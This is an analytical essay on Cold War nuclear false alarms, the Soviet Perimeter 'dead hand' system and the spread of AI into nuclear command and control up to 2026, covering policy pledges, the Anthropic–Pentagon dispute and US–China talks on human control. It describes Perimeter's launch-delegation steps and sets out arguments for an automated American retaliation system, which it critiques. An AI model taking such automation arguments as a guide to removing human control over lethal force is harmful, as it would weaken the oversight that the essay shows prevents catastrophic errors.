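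Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and SAC and the Pentagon were seeing different attacks. The incident lasted about 30 minutes, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to Carter. The Pentagon duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to make sure everybody knew there was no threat. But the routine for such a conference included preparing the Pacific Command's airborne command post for take-off, and it took off after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was happening.

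NORAD then ran its equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June the false warning returned. SAC's crews started their engines again. Investigators traced the error to a 46-cent integrated circuit in the equipment that assembled messages for the other command posts. NORAD sent these messages continuously to show that the lines were working. They had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the faulty circuit changed some of the zeros to 2s at random. NORAD's staff had no display of the outgoing messages, so they could not see that they were reporting an attack.

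The format was a worse mistake than the chip, because a single wrong digit would look like an attack. NORAD changed the format, added the missing display and began checking outgoing messages against the original data. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's reports with the sensors before alerting the crews. In 1985 the GAO, Congress's investigative agency, put the cost of correcting the chip, the test procedures and the test facilities at more than $16 million.

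The best-known story from these months comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, later director of the CIA. In his account, Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States must hit back and was a minute from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed nothing. In 2012 the National Security Archive dated these calls to 9 November 1979, but Kimball (2019) gives 3 June 1980. June fits better because the alarm of 3 June began in the middle of the night and Odom described the conference call he monitored then as "eerie". The faulty chip blamed for that alarm turned zeros into 2s, which could explain the 2,200 but not the 250.

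Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war, since people had judged the data correctly at every step. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, told Carter that "human safeguards" would prevent any irretrievable action. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, was less confident. He pointed out that the same errors during a crisis, or alongside a real Soviet missile test, might have made officers more nervous. The GAO thought American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

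The officers did well in both years, but the safeguard also depended on a second source of data that did not pass through the faulty equipment. Hart and Goldwater raised the problem of whether officers busy hunting for an error could recognise a real attack that followed it. A second source would not necessarily solve this problem.

Nobody knew how Soviet officers would interpret American bombers starting their engines. A journalist asked whether the American and Soviet warning systems could set each other off. An unnamed American official replied, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do".

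### Petrov's five missiles, 26 September 1983

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the overnight commander at Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet warning satellites. Relations with the United States were very bad, and three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that in 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, had made it the agency's main objective not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. By 1983 he was leading the Soviet Union.

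The satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov had learned to expect hundreds of missiles in a real attack, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He told his superiors that the alarm was false. In a later interview he said that he became certain only after 23 minutes, when nothing had happened. The usual explanation is that the satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

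Petrov was in a harder position than the officers at SAC. They could see within seconds that a second source showed no attack, but Soviet radars could not see over the horizon to the American silos, so the lack of a radar detection proved little at first. Petrov had to judge whether the attack made sense. This worked because starting a nuclear war with five missiles would have been absurd. It would not have worked in November 1979, when the test data imitated the sort of attack everybody expected.

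Petrov, who is popularly credited with single-handedly preventing a nuclear war, could not launch anything himself. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022), following a 1999 Washington Post report, describes his job as alerting his superiors. Blair believed that the leaders would have retaliated if they had heard that an attack was on its way and had only a couple of minutes to decide.

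Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, thinks the danger was much smaller. The computer automatically sent its alarm up the chain of command, where at least three higher command centres would have assessed it. The General Staff could then at most have issued a preliminary command, which would have made the forces ready to retaliate. On his account, the Soviet Union would have launched missiles only after nuclear weapons had exploded on its territory. Podvig still thinks Petrov deserves praise, because it took courage to contradict a system whose designers were proud that computers made the assessment, and because Petrov did not know what his superiors would do.

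The evidence on Soviet policy does not settle the matter. In 1969 a Soviet specialist on America told an American official that after a warning both sides would empty their silos. During Carter's presidency, American intelligence reported that up to 70 per cent of Soviet land-based missiles could be ready to launch in about three minutes. But missiles meant to fire in a pause between enemy strikes would also need to launch quickly, so the report fits either policy. Podvig's account of the procedure is more detailed and probably describes what Soviet forces planned to do, though frightened leaders might not have followed the plan in the autumn of 1983.

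The sources for the incident are also thin. *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), published by the PIR Center, a Russian research institute, raises the question in its subtitle of whether the story is fact or fiction, and notes that Western media have told it since 1993. One semi-official Russian history puts the alarm in July 1983. It also records that the defence minister spoke severely to the system's chief designer, so something had clearly gone wrong.

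### A research rocket, 25 January 1995

After the Cold War, a research rocket set off an alarm in Russia. Norwegian and American scientists had launched it from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. On Russian radar it resembled a missile from an American submarine. A lone missile was a more plausible attack than the five in Petrov's false alarm, because an attacker might explode one warhead at high altitude to blind the radars before the main strike. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

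The doubt lasted for some minutes, until the radar showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. It came down near Spitsbergen. *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (Inter Press Service, 2019) records that President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated his mobile nuclear command system. The incident is often described as the only time a leader has opened a nuclear briefcase because of a warning, though most of the evidence for how seriously Moscow took the alarm is Yeltsin's own remark. He was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and may have wanted to remind people of Russia's missiles.

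### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet rocket forces began in 1959 with a rather simple command system of the kind the artillery used, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2020). By the 1970s Soviet leaders feared that American missiles would kill them before they could give an order. The Americans had the same fear. A 1981 Pentagon report found that the United States might lose its command posts only three and a half minutes after a Soviet submarine's first missile left the water, too little time to assess a warning and send an order.

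By the usual account, Soviet engineers began work on Perimeter in 1974. In a November 1984 test, a rocket broadcast an order to a missile at the Baikonur range, and the missile launched. The system went on duty in January 1985, so it was not available on the night of Petrov's alarm. The American journalist David Hoffman describes the procedure in his book *The Dead Hand*, and Warrior Maven quotes the central passage. The following sequence draws on that passage and on the account of Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear command systems.

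1. Perimeter is dormant in peacetime. In a crisis, leaders who fear an attack switch it on by sending a "permission sanction".
2. A small crew of duty officers goes down to a concrete sphere deep underground, hard enough to survive nearby explosions.
3. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Hoffman mentions seismic evidence, and other accounts add light, radiation and air pressure.
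4. The system checks its links to the General Staff. While they work, it waits, because somebody who can give the order is presumably still alive.
5. If explosions have occurred and all the links are dead, authority to launch passes to the crew in the sphere.
6. The crew launches the command rockets, modified SS-17 missiles with radio transmitters in place of warheads. As they fly over the country, they broadcast the launch order to the missiles that remain.

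Each condition covers a weakness in the others. An earthquake might fool the seismic sensors, but it would not normally cut every link to Moscow. A communications failure like the one that alarmed SAC in November 1961 would not count without explosions, and neither would matter unless the leaders had switched the system on. But in a crisis the leaders would presumably have switched Perimeter on already, and a single nuclear explosion in Moscow could then satisfy the other two conditions at once. That explosion might be an accident or an attack by a third country, and the crew could not find out who was responsible.

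### Was anybody in the loop?

Blair brought Perimeter to public attention in 1993. The *New York Times* then described a system that, once officials had switched it on, would signal the rockets itself if sensors detected an attack on Moscow and its links to commanders were broken. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* quotes the *Times* description and notes that for years experts called the system entirely automatic.

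Yarynich and Hoffman both say that the crew had to act. Yarynich is the strongest witness because he helped to build the system, though that also gave him some reason to present it as sensible. Hoffman relied on him a good deal, so their accounts are not fully independent. According to Hoffman, Blair was uneasy that the system "put launch orders in the hands of a few, with so much automation". This worry assumes a crew, so it is compatible with Yarynich's and Hoffman's accounts.

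The three also fit with reports that the Soviet Union considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. Hoffman writes that designers studied one in which a computer alone would give the launch order. Viktor Surikov, a Soviet missile specialist interviewed after the Cold War, said he had helped design such a system and that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the General Staff, turned it down. All of this comes from a few people who spoke years later. On present evidence, Perimeter probably could not launch without people, but only Russian documents could prove it.

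Even with a crew, Perimeter may have had very few people between its sensors and an attack. Its rockets resembled those of the American Emergency Rocket Communications System, and The War Zone calls the two systems very similar. But the American rockets only relayed an order to crews who still had to turn their keys, while by most descriptions Perimeter's rockets signalled directly to missiles in their silos. If so, the officers in the sphere were the last people who could refuse to launch.

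### Revenge as a reason to wait

Yarynich argued that Perimeter made a hasty launch less likely. A leader who sees an alarm and believes that he must fire now or never may launch missiles over a false alarm caused by a flock of birds. If he can switch on a system that will retaliate after his death, he can wait to see whether the warheads arrive.

The effect can be put in numbers. Suppose that an alarm has a probability *p* of being real. The leader puts a value *V* on retaliating against a real attack and a cost *L* on starting a war by mistake. If he waits, there is a chance *r* that his country will retaliate anyway. Firing at once is worth *pV* − (1 − *p*)*L*, and waiting is worth *prV*. He therefore does better to fire only if

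*p* > *L* / (*L* + *V*(1 − *r*)).

A leader might think a mistaken war four times as bad as a failure to retaliate. If no order could survive an attack (*r* = 0), he should fire once he is more than 80 per cent sure that the attack is real. If Perimeter gives a 90 per cent chance of retaliation, he has to be almost 98 per cent sure. If Perimeter is certain to work, he should never fire early.

Thomas Schelling had wanted to remove the pressure to launch quickly by making the weapons able to survive an attack, and Perimeter did the same for the launch order. This reasoning leaves out the chance that Perimeter itself would make a mistake, a risk the leaders would have run in a crisis, when they were most likely to switch the system on. It also assumes that the leaders trusted Perimeter. Nobody seems to have shown that it ever influenced a Soviet leader's decision.

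Yarynich's argument would also explain why the Soviet government kept Perimeter secret. If the system was meant to frighten Washington, not announcing it was as foolish as keeping quiet about the machine in *Dr. Strangelove*. But only Soviet leaders needed to know about it if the purpose was to calm them. That may not have been the original aim, however, since governments also keep weapons secret out of habit.

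Perimeter also left people more control than Herman Kahn's doomsday machine would have. Soviet leaders chose when to switch it on, and a crew could refuse to launch. The system used the existing arsenal, which could still have killed hundreds of millions of people.

### One bunker and one machine

In its last step, Perimeter resembles AM more closely than any other real system of the period, because authority to launch, which normally passed through several headquarters, ended up in one place. But the leaders delegated that authority to the crew, and only in case the leaders died. In Gorrister's account, nobody gives AM permission, and AM takes control while its builders are still alive.

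The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 ended quickly because Omaha, the Pentagon and Colorado had separate data, disagreed, and could telephone one another. The crew in the sphere would have had to decide without such checks, because they would be given the decision only if contact had been lost. AM also has no one to consult, because he has absorbed the other war computers, but unlike the crew he has no doubts.

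## Artificial intelligence in nuclear command, 2018–2026

Perimeter's designers could have written its rules on a single page. Since about 2018, governments and their critics have argued over artificial intelligence (AI) programs whose rules nobody can write down that way. AI now mostly means machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in a large number of examples instead of following instructions for each case.

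In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the first Trump administration promised to modernise nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which the United States had last thoroughly updated almost thirty years earlier. Some of the equipment was older. Until 2019 the Air Force ran a network descended from 465L, the system SAC had asked for in the 1950s, on computers that read eight-inch floppy disks.

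At the end of 2026, no government had said that a computer may order a nuclear attack. Officials say much less about the work that comes before the order, which includes reading sensors, combining and summarising the information, and suggesting what to do.

| Job | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading sensors | Detection is automatic. A contractor has developed machine learning to remove false tracks. | Detection is automatic. Any use of AI is secret. | Detection is new and largely automatic. Any use of AI is secret. |
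| Combining and summarising | Strategic Command analyses data with AI. The Pentagon plans a tool for warning data. | Officials claim to use AI in general military command. Nuclear use is secret. | The army is buying AI for intelligence work. Nuclear use is secret. |
| Suggesting options | AI helps to plan conventional operations. Officials have announced no nuclear use. | Little is public. | Researchers have tested AI commanders in simulated conventional battles. |
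| Launching | Policy requires human action. | Perimeter apparently needs a crew. Its present form is secret. | The government has endorsed human control. Its procedures are secret. |

More is publicly known about American programs than about other countries', mainly because American officials have to ask Congress for money in public. Even so, nobody outside the government can say which programs would have affected what a President saw on screen.

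### Reading the sensors

American radars already detect and track missiles with little human help, as the Thule radar did in 1960. Machine learning might help them tell missiles from other objects. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Engineers could also compare the heat of a suspected launch with recordings of earlier ones, or train a program to notice when a sensor's readings look wrong. A program that checked outgoing messages for odd patterns might have caught the faulty chip of June 1980, though the display that NORAD added afterwards would have caught it too.

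A program of this kind can recognise a missile, but it has much less evidence for judging whether somebody has started a war. Agahi points out that this judgement depends on political and military circumstances about which the system may have no information. The Norwegian rocket of 1995, for example, was a real rocket but not an attack. Engineers also have no recordings of a real nuclear missile attack, so they must train their programs on tests, satellite launches and simulations, which is the difficulty Norbert Wiener described in 1960.

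China's position has changed the most since 1967, when it had no missile-warning radar. In its December 2025 report to Congress on Chinese forces, the Pentagon estimated that Chinese satellites could detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and warn a command centre within three or four minutes. The Pentagon believes that China is moving towards an "early-warning counterstrike" posture, meaning launch on warning. President Vladimir Putin announced in 2019 that Russia was helping China build its warning system.

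### Combining the reports

In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, announced plans for a tool to combine data from satellites, radars and other intelligence sources. The tool is meant to find connections that analysts would miss.

Strategic Command, which replaced SAC in 1992, says it already uses AI. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by its director Daryl Kimball, quotes two of its commanders. In October 2024 one said AI would give a "decision advantage". In March 2026 his successor called AI and machine learning "integral" to the command's mission because they help it interpret vast streams of data.

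Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, two American defence analysts, give a more restrained account in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026). They judge that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, and their nuclear example is protecting NC3 from cyberattack. Both accounts may be right, since Strategic Command's analysts can use AI every day without any of it reaching the warning displays. The commander also had a reason to sound keen, because he was describing his part in a Pentagon campaign for an "AI-first" workforce.

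Combining data could weaken the safeguard that worked in 1979 and 1980, when officers compared sources that did not share equipment. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that one alarm in 100,000 comes from a real attack, and that a sensor system detects 99 per cent of attacks but also wrongly confirms one false alarm in a thousand. If *b* is the share of alarms that are real, *d* the detection rate and *f* the rate of wrong confirmations, the chance that a confirmed alarm is real is

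*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

With one system, the chance that an alarm signals a real attack is about 1 per cent. If a second system with the same error rates independently confirms the alarm, the chance rises to about 91 per cent. But if both sets of data pass through one program, and a fault in it makes both systems falsely appear to confirm an attack one time in 10,000, the chance falls to about 9 per cent. The officer still sees two confirmations on his screen, and he cannot know that they share a fault unless he can look at the original data.

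A careful designer could avoid this by keeping the raw feeds beside the summary. Whether American designers will do so is not public.

### Suggesting options

Kimball reports that some enthusiasts want AI to help commanders, including the President, choose among nuclear options. A program could in principle match the options to the incoming attack far faster than a staff officer, and it might find a smaller response than any in a handbook like the one from the 1960s. But the President would have almost no time to ask how the program had chosen that response.

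The closest evidence is from conventional war. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit gave Scale AI a contract for Thunderforge, a project to use AI agents for planning at American headquarters in the Pacific and Europe. The armed forces used AI to find and rank targets in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, and Agahi says AI greatly shortened the work.

On the first day of that war, a strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi treats this as a warning about relying on AI assessments without checking the underlying intelligence. Press accounts of the preliminary military inquiry attributed the strike to outdated information about the building and left AI's role unclear, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. The outdated information is still worrying, because faster planning leaves less time to notice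 such an error before a strike.

Researchers at a Chinese military college have let an AI commander run simulated battles in the laboratory, according to a 2024 report in the *South China Morning Post*. No public account connects that work with nuclear weapons.

### The American "dead hand"

The best-known American argument for automating the launch decision appeared in August 2019 on the website War on the Rocks. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who had both worked in Air Force education, argued that America needed its own dead hand, an idea they expected would remind readers of *Dr. Strangelove*. New Russian weapons, including low-flying cruise missiles and very fast gliding warheads, could leave the President less time to decide than the old command system needed. They proposed a system based on AI, "with predetermined response decisions", that would detect an attack, decide how to respond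 and direct the forces.

Their argument has some merit. Pentagon analysts found in 1960 that a surprise attack could kill everyone authorized to order retaliation. A President who settles his response in advance can do it calmly, with advisers, instead of in six minutes on the telephone, and he would still have made the choice himself. The threat would also be more believable, for the reasons Schelling and Kahn gave.

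Short warning does not by itself justify automatic firing. An attack that arrives in a few minutes can destroy Washington and the missile silos, but the attacker could not easily find the missile submarines that the United States keeps at sea. Leaders therefore do not need to fire before the warheads land, as long as the order can still be passed on afterwards, which is what Perimeter was designed to do. A system that both detects an attack and decides to respond could fire on warning alone, before any explosion, and would then depend entirely on its sensors.

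Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, rejected the idea within weeks. He said he wanted AI almost everywhere else in the department, but that nuclear command was the one area that gave him pause. Lowther and McGiffin repeated their case in 2024, and no administration has taken it up.

### The Dead Hand on social media

The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in a 2011 newspaper interview that Perimeter still exists. Later reports describe improvements without explaining them, and it is not publicly known whether they include AI. Since 2018 Putin has also promoted Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo that could cross an ocean by itself. It would choose parts of its route, but a person would presumably have to launch it.

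In the summer of 2025, Perimeter came up in an online quarrel between President Trump and Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president and now deputy chairman of its Security Council. Trump had shortened a deadline for Russia to end its war in Ukraine, and Medvedev called each new ultimatum a step towards war. Trump mocked the "dead economies" of Russia and India and told Medvedev to watch his words. On 31 July Medvedev replied that Trump should remember his favourite films about the walking dead, and how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be.

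The next day Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines "to be positioned in the appropriate regions". He did not say whether they were nuclear-armed or only nuclear-powered. The United States always has some of both at sea, so the order may have changed very little. On 4 August Putin's spokesman said that American submarines were on duty anyway and that everyone should be careful with nuclear rhetoric.

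Medvedev has no known part in launching Russian missiles, and he threatens nuclear war fairly often. His message gives no information about how Perimeter works or whether anyone had switched it on. It does show a change in how Russians use the system, because Soviet leaders kept it secret while Medvedev used it as a threat. Trump, or any other president, would find such a threat hard to assess, because Perimeter looks the same from Washington whether it is switched on or dormant.

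### SAGE's old task

The Golden Dome, the missile defence system that Trump ordered in January 2025, is the closest modern successor to SAGE. Like SAGE, it is supposed to connect sensors across a continent, track everything that approaches and direct weapons to it. In May 2025, Trump put the cost at $175 billion. That month, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the interceptors in orbit alone might cost between $161 billion and $542 billion.

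Some of those interceptors are meant to hit missiles while their engines are still burning, which for a modern solid-fuel missile lasts about three minutes. As a rough calculation, suppose that satellites need 45 seconds to detect the missile and establish its course, and that an interceptor 500 kilometres away averages five kilometres a second. The interceptor would take 100 seconds to arrive, leaving about 35 seconds for everything else. At SAGE, two officers had to act before a missile could launch, and they had minutes to do it. With these interceptors, a person could probably authorise the system to fire during a crisis, or stop it, but could hardly examine each target.

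An automatic defence is much less dangerous than an automatic attack, because a mistaken interception destroys a rocket rather than a country. But China and Russia together launch satellites about a hundred times a year, and a satellite launcher looks much like a missile in its first minutes of flight. If an American weapon shot one down during a crisis, Moscow or Beijing might take it for the start of a war.

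SAGE's planners had little need to worry that their system would provoke an attack on itself, but missile defence has that problem because an enemy who fears losing his ability to retaliate may want to build more missiles or fire them earlier.

### What the rules require

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar pledge that year. Taken literally, the word "informing" extends the promise to warning displays and any AI-written summary for the President.

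In December 2024, Congress declared in section 1638 of that year's defence authorisation act that the Pentagon's use of AI should not compromise the checking of orders or the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear weapons. The section is a statement of policy and carries no penalty. It does not cover how the President gets his information, so a staff could let AI choose the options and write the briefing and still comply, as long as officers turned the launch keys.

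Other weapons come under a Pentagon directive, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a human in the loop. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human responsibility and the skills of people who work with AI. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Congress had passed neither by late November, and that Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

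On 16 November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time China had said so jointly with the United States. Scharre and Depp, who had argued for such a statement, call it a valuable first step. However, the statement is only one sentence, and neither government offered a way to verify it. Verification is hard because programs, unlike missile silos, cannot be counted from a satellite. Russia has not joined such a statement.

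In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, on the risks of AI in nuclear command. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* reports that no nuclear-armed state supported it and that these states objected to vague language. Pravda.Ru is a poor source and gives no vote count, and states that did not support the text may have abstained. Its claim that the resolution prohibits AI from starting a strike is too strong, since the Assembly can only recommend. Still, if the report is right, the United States and China declined to vote for a principle much like the one they had announced together a year before. They seem willing to describe human control as their own policy but not to let other countries define it.

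### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, disagreed over who sets the limits on the military's use of the model. Their July 2025 contract, worth up to $200 million, did not allow the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The Pentagon wanted the right to use the model for any lawful purpose, and Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree.

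Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused. He thought that autonomous weapons might one day be necessary, but argued that current AI systems were not reliable enough. The Pentagon replied that the law already restricted it and that a supplier should not have a veto over military operations. On the day of the deadline, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months to phase them out, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, and in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation.

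None of this concerned launching nuclear weapons, and nobody had proposed letting Claude do so, but one episode did touch on command. *The Washington Post* reported that Pentagon officials had asked Amodei whether they could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile headed for the United States. According to an official, he replied that they could call him and work it out. Anthropic said the official's account was false and that it had agreed to missile-defence uses.

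Whoever is right about the conversation, officials used the example of an incoming missile because it is the best case for removing a restriction, since there is no time to telephone a supplier while a warhead is falling. But the example is a reason to settle the rules for missile defence beforehand, and it gives little support to a general right to automate the choice of targets. The word "lawful" also leaves much open. Section 1638 deals with carrying out a President's nuclear order, so a contract limited only by the law would allow AI in nearly all the work that leads up to one.

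The armed forces meanwhile went on using Claude in the campaign against Iran, according to newspaper reports in the first days of the war.

### Red lines, a hotline and fail-safe reviews

In September 2026, the American specialist Melanie Sisson, of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Chinese specialist Tianjiao Jiang, of Fudan University in Shanghai, published proposals for their two governments. Both had taken part in a dialogue on AI that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes their proposals.

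Sisson argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or its most important infrastructure. An autonomous program might malfunction, exceed its instructions or be taken over by someone else, and the country under attack could have only minutes to work out whether its rival had ordered the attack. Jiang wants explicit red lines that bar AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack a nuclear command system. He also asks for a common definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise each side could apply the phrase to whatever it was already doing.

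His third proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents. He imagines a defensive program in one country reacting automatically to suspicious activity. The other country takes the reaction for an attack and hits back before anybody understands what has happened. A message that the first move was accidental, or still under investigation, might prevent this if it arrived quickly and was believed. The President in *Fail-Safe* has the same difficulty proving that an attack is a mistake, but a cyberattack leaves less visible evidence than six bombers.

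Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, doubts that the existing military hotline works. Chinese officials did not answer American calls in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. She explains that junior officers dare not speak until the leadership has agreed on a response, which may take days. A new line would reach the same officers. It could still be useful if both governments agreed in advance on a few standard messages that a duty officer could send without asking permission, but Beijing would have to trust its officers more than it seems to now.

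Neither government has endorsed the proposals. A modest version may be easier to agree on than a treaty. In research for the British Foreign Office on non-nuclear command systems, RAND found shared research and crisis channels more feasible than binding agreements. It also concluded that the trend toward faster, more connected systems could be destabilising, because such systems are easier to disrupt and a government unsure that its command would survive may be tempted to strike first.

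In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, calls on each nuclear power to start with new fail-safe reviews of its own equipment. Fail-safe reviews are independent, regular examinations of everything that could lead to the accidental or unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States held a well-known one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021.

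Williams thinks that keeping a human in the loop is necessary but not enough. AI may already have shaped the intelligence, targeting and warning that a commander sees, or sped everything up so much that the commander has to rely on it. Earlier reviewers could assume that a system would behave largely as its designers intended and that engineers could test it adequately. She doubts that either assumption holds for AI. The people who build the most advanced models and the people who run nuclear operations mostly do not understand each other's fields.

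The great advantage of her proposal is that it needs no agreement with an enemy, but it depends on reviewers being able to find the faults. The Bomarc engineers found theirs because they could trace every wire. Reviewers of a large AI model would have to rely more on limiting what the model is connected to.

### Washington and Shenzhen

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both official texts, which differ mainly in that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, the term Trump prefers, while the Chinese State Council calls it AI. The governments promise talks on "risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November. Neither text mentions nuclear weapons. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes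 a November speech in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping "human judgment firmly in command".

For a few days, a more specific agreement seemed possible. The *South China Morning Post* reported that the United States, Russia and China were discussing limits on AI in nuclear command in preparation for a meeting of their leaders in Shenzhen. Fakti.bg's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals*, a summary of that report and others, describes Russia as the most cautious of the three because formal limits might restrict its freedom of action. Any such limits would presumably have raised the subject of Perimeter.

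The leaders met on 19 November. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of their four-point declaration. They repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but did not mention AI. Even a dialogue would be an improvement, because the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals had expired in February.

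Trump and Xi also met separately that day. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. His remark was general and did not mention weapons. Bessent went much further on American television the next day. He said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decisions AI makes, and that it should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails".

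Both accounts may be accurate, but only the American one mentions a military agreement, and it comes from an interview. The agreement it describes is broader than the Biden–Xi statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is also looser. Biden and Xi spoke of human control over a decision, while Bessent spoke of human involvement and did not say what counts as a major action. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

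Under Bessent's wording, an officer who approves whatever the computer recommends counts as involved. So does the crew in Perimeter's concrete sphere, although Russia was not a party to the understanding and has made no such promise.

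## What the Cold War record and its fiction show about military AI

Arab News began a September 2026 article on AI in warfare with Petrov's false alarm of 1983. Petrov told the BBC thirty years later that nobody would have contradicted him if he had reported a real attack, and that "they were lucky it was me on shift that night". People who write about military AI like this story because it illustrates their argument that AI should advise people and never replace them. They argue that warning machines fail in ways their designers did not foresee, that the people on duty have only minutes to notice, and that the person who does notice has knowledge of the world that the machine lacks.

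Rob Maness, a retired US Air Force colonel who served in the Pentagon's command centre, makes a broader version of the argument in Townhall. He wants two people to approve any irreversible action, and he says that "the model recommended it" is not a chain of command. He would also borrow deterrence, arms control and export controls from nuclear policy. He accepts that the comparison has limits, because governments built and owned nuclear weapons, while private companies build most advanced AI and anybody can copy a finished model.

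### What the officers knew

The false alarms, from the Moon over Thule in 1960 to the stray digits of 1980, strongly support the claim about unforeseen errors. The claim about human judgement needs qualifying. In 1960 the computer predicted no impact points, and in 1961, 1979 and 1980 the officers were right mainly because they had a second source of information and a few minutes to check it. A second computer with the same independent data might have done as well.

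Petrov's case is different, because he had to rely on his judgement that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. A programmer could have written a rule based on this judgement, to ignore any attack of fewer than, say, ten missiles, but it would have dismissed the lone rocket of 1995, which the Russian radar crews had good reason to take seriously. Whether a small attack makes sense depends on circumstances that a rule written in advance would probably miss.

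### A small sample

Six well-known alarms between 1960 and 1995 ended without a launch. If each was a fair test of whether people stop a false alarm, a failure rate of 1 per cent would give them a 94 per cent chance of passing all six. A failure rate of 10 per cent would still give them a 53 per cent chance, and even a rate of 39 per cent would give them a 5 per cent chance. The six alarms therefore do little to show whether the true rate is nearer 1 per cent or 10 per cent.

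The sample is also biased. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) points out that we can observe only crises that ended without nuclear use, which he calls survivorship bias. He is writing about the taboo on using nuclear weapons, which may be weaker than it looks, but the same bias applies to false alarms. If an officer had believed the Thule radar and nuclear war had followed, fewer historians would have survived to write about it.

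None of this strengthens the case for automation. The alarms cannot show that people are reliable, but there is no record of how a machine with authority to launch would have behaved.

### Overruling the machine, and obeying it

People also make mistakes that a machine does not. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Lauren Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. This slightly overstates what the system did. The Navy's investigation found that the system's records showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while sailors reported that it was descending towards them. In both accounts, the crew misjudged the aircraft despite having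 context that the computer lacked, and the computer's data were correct.

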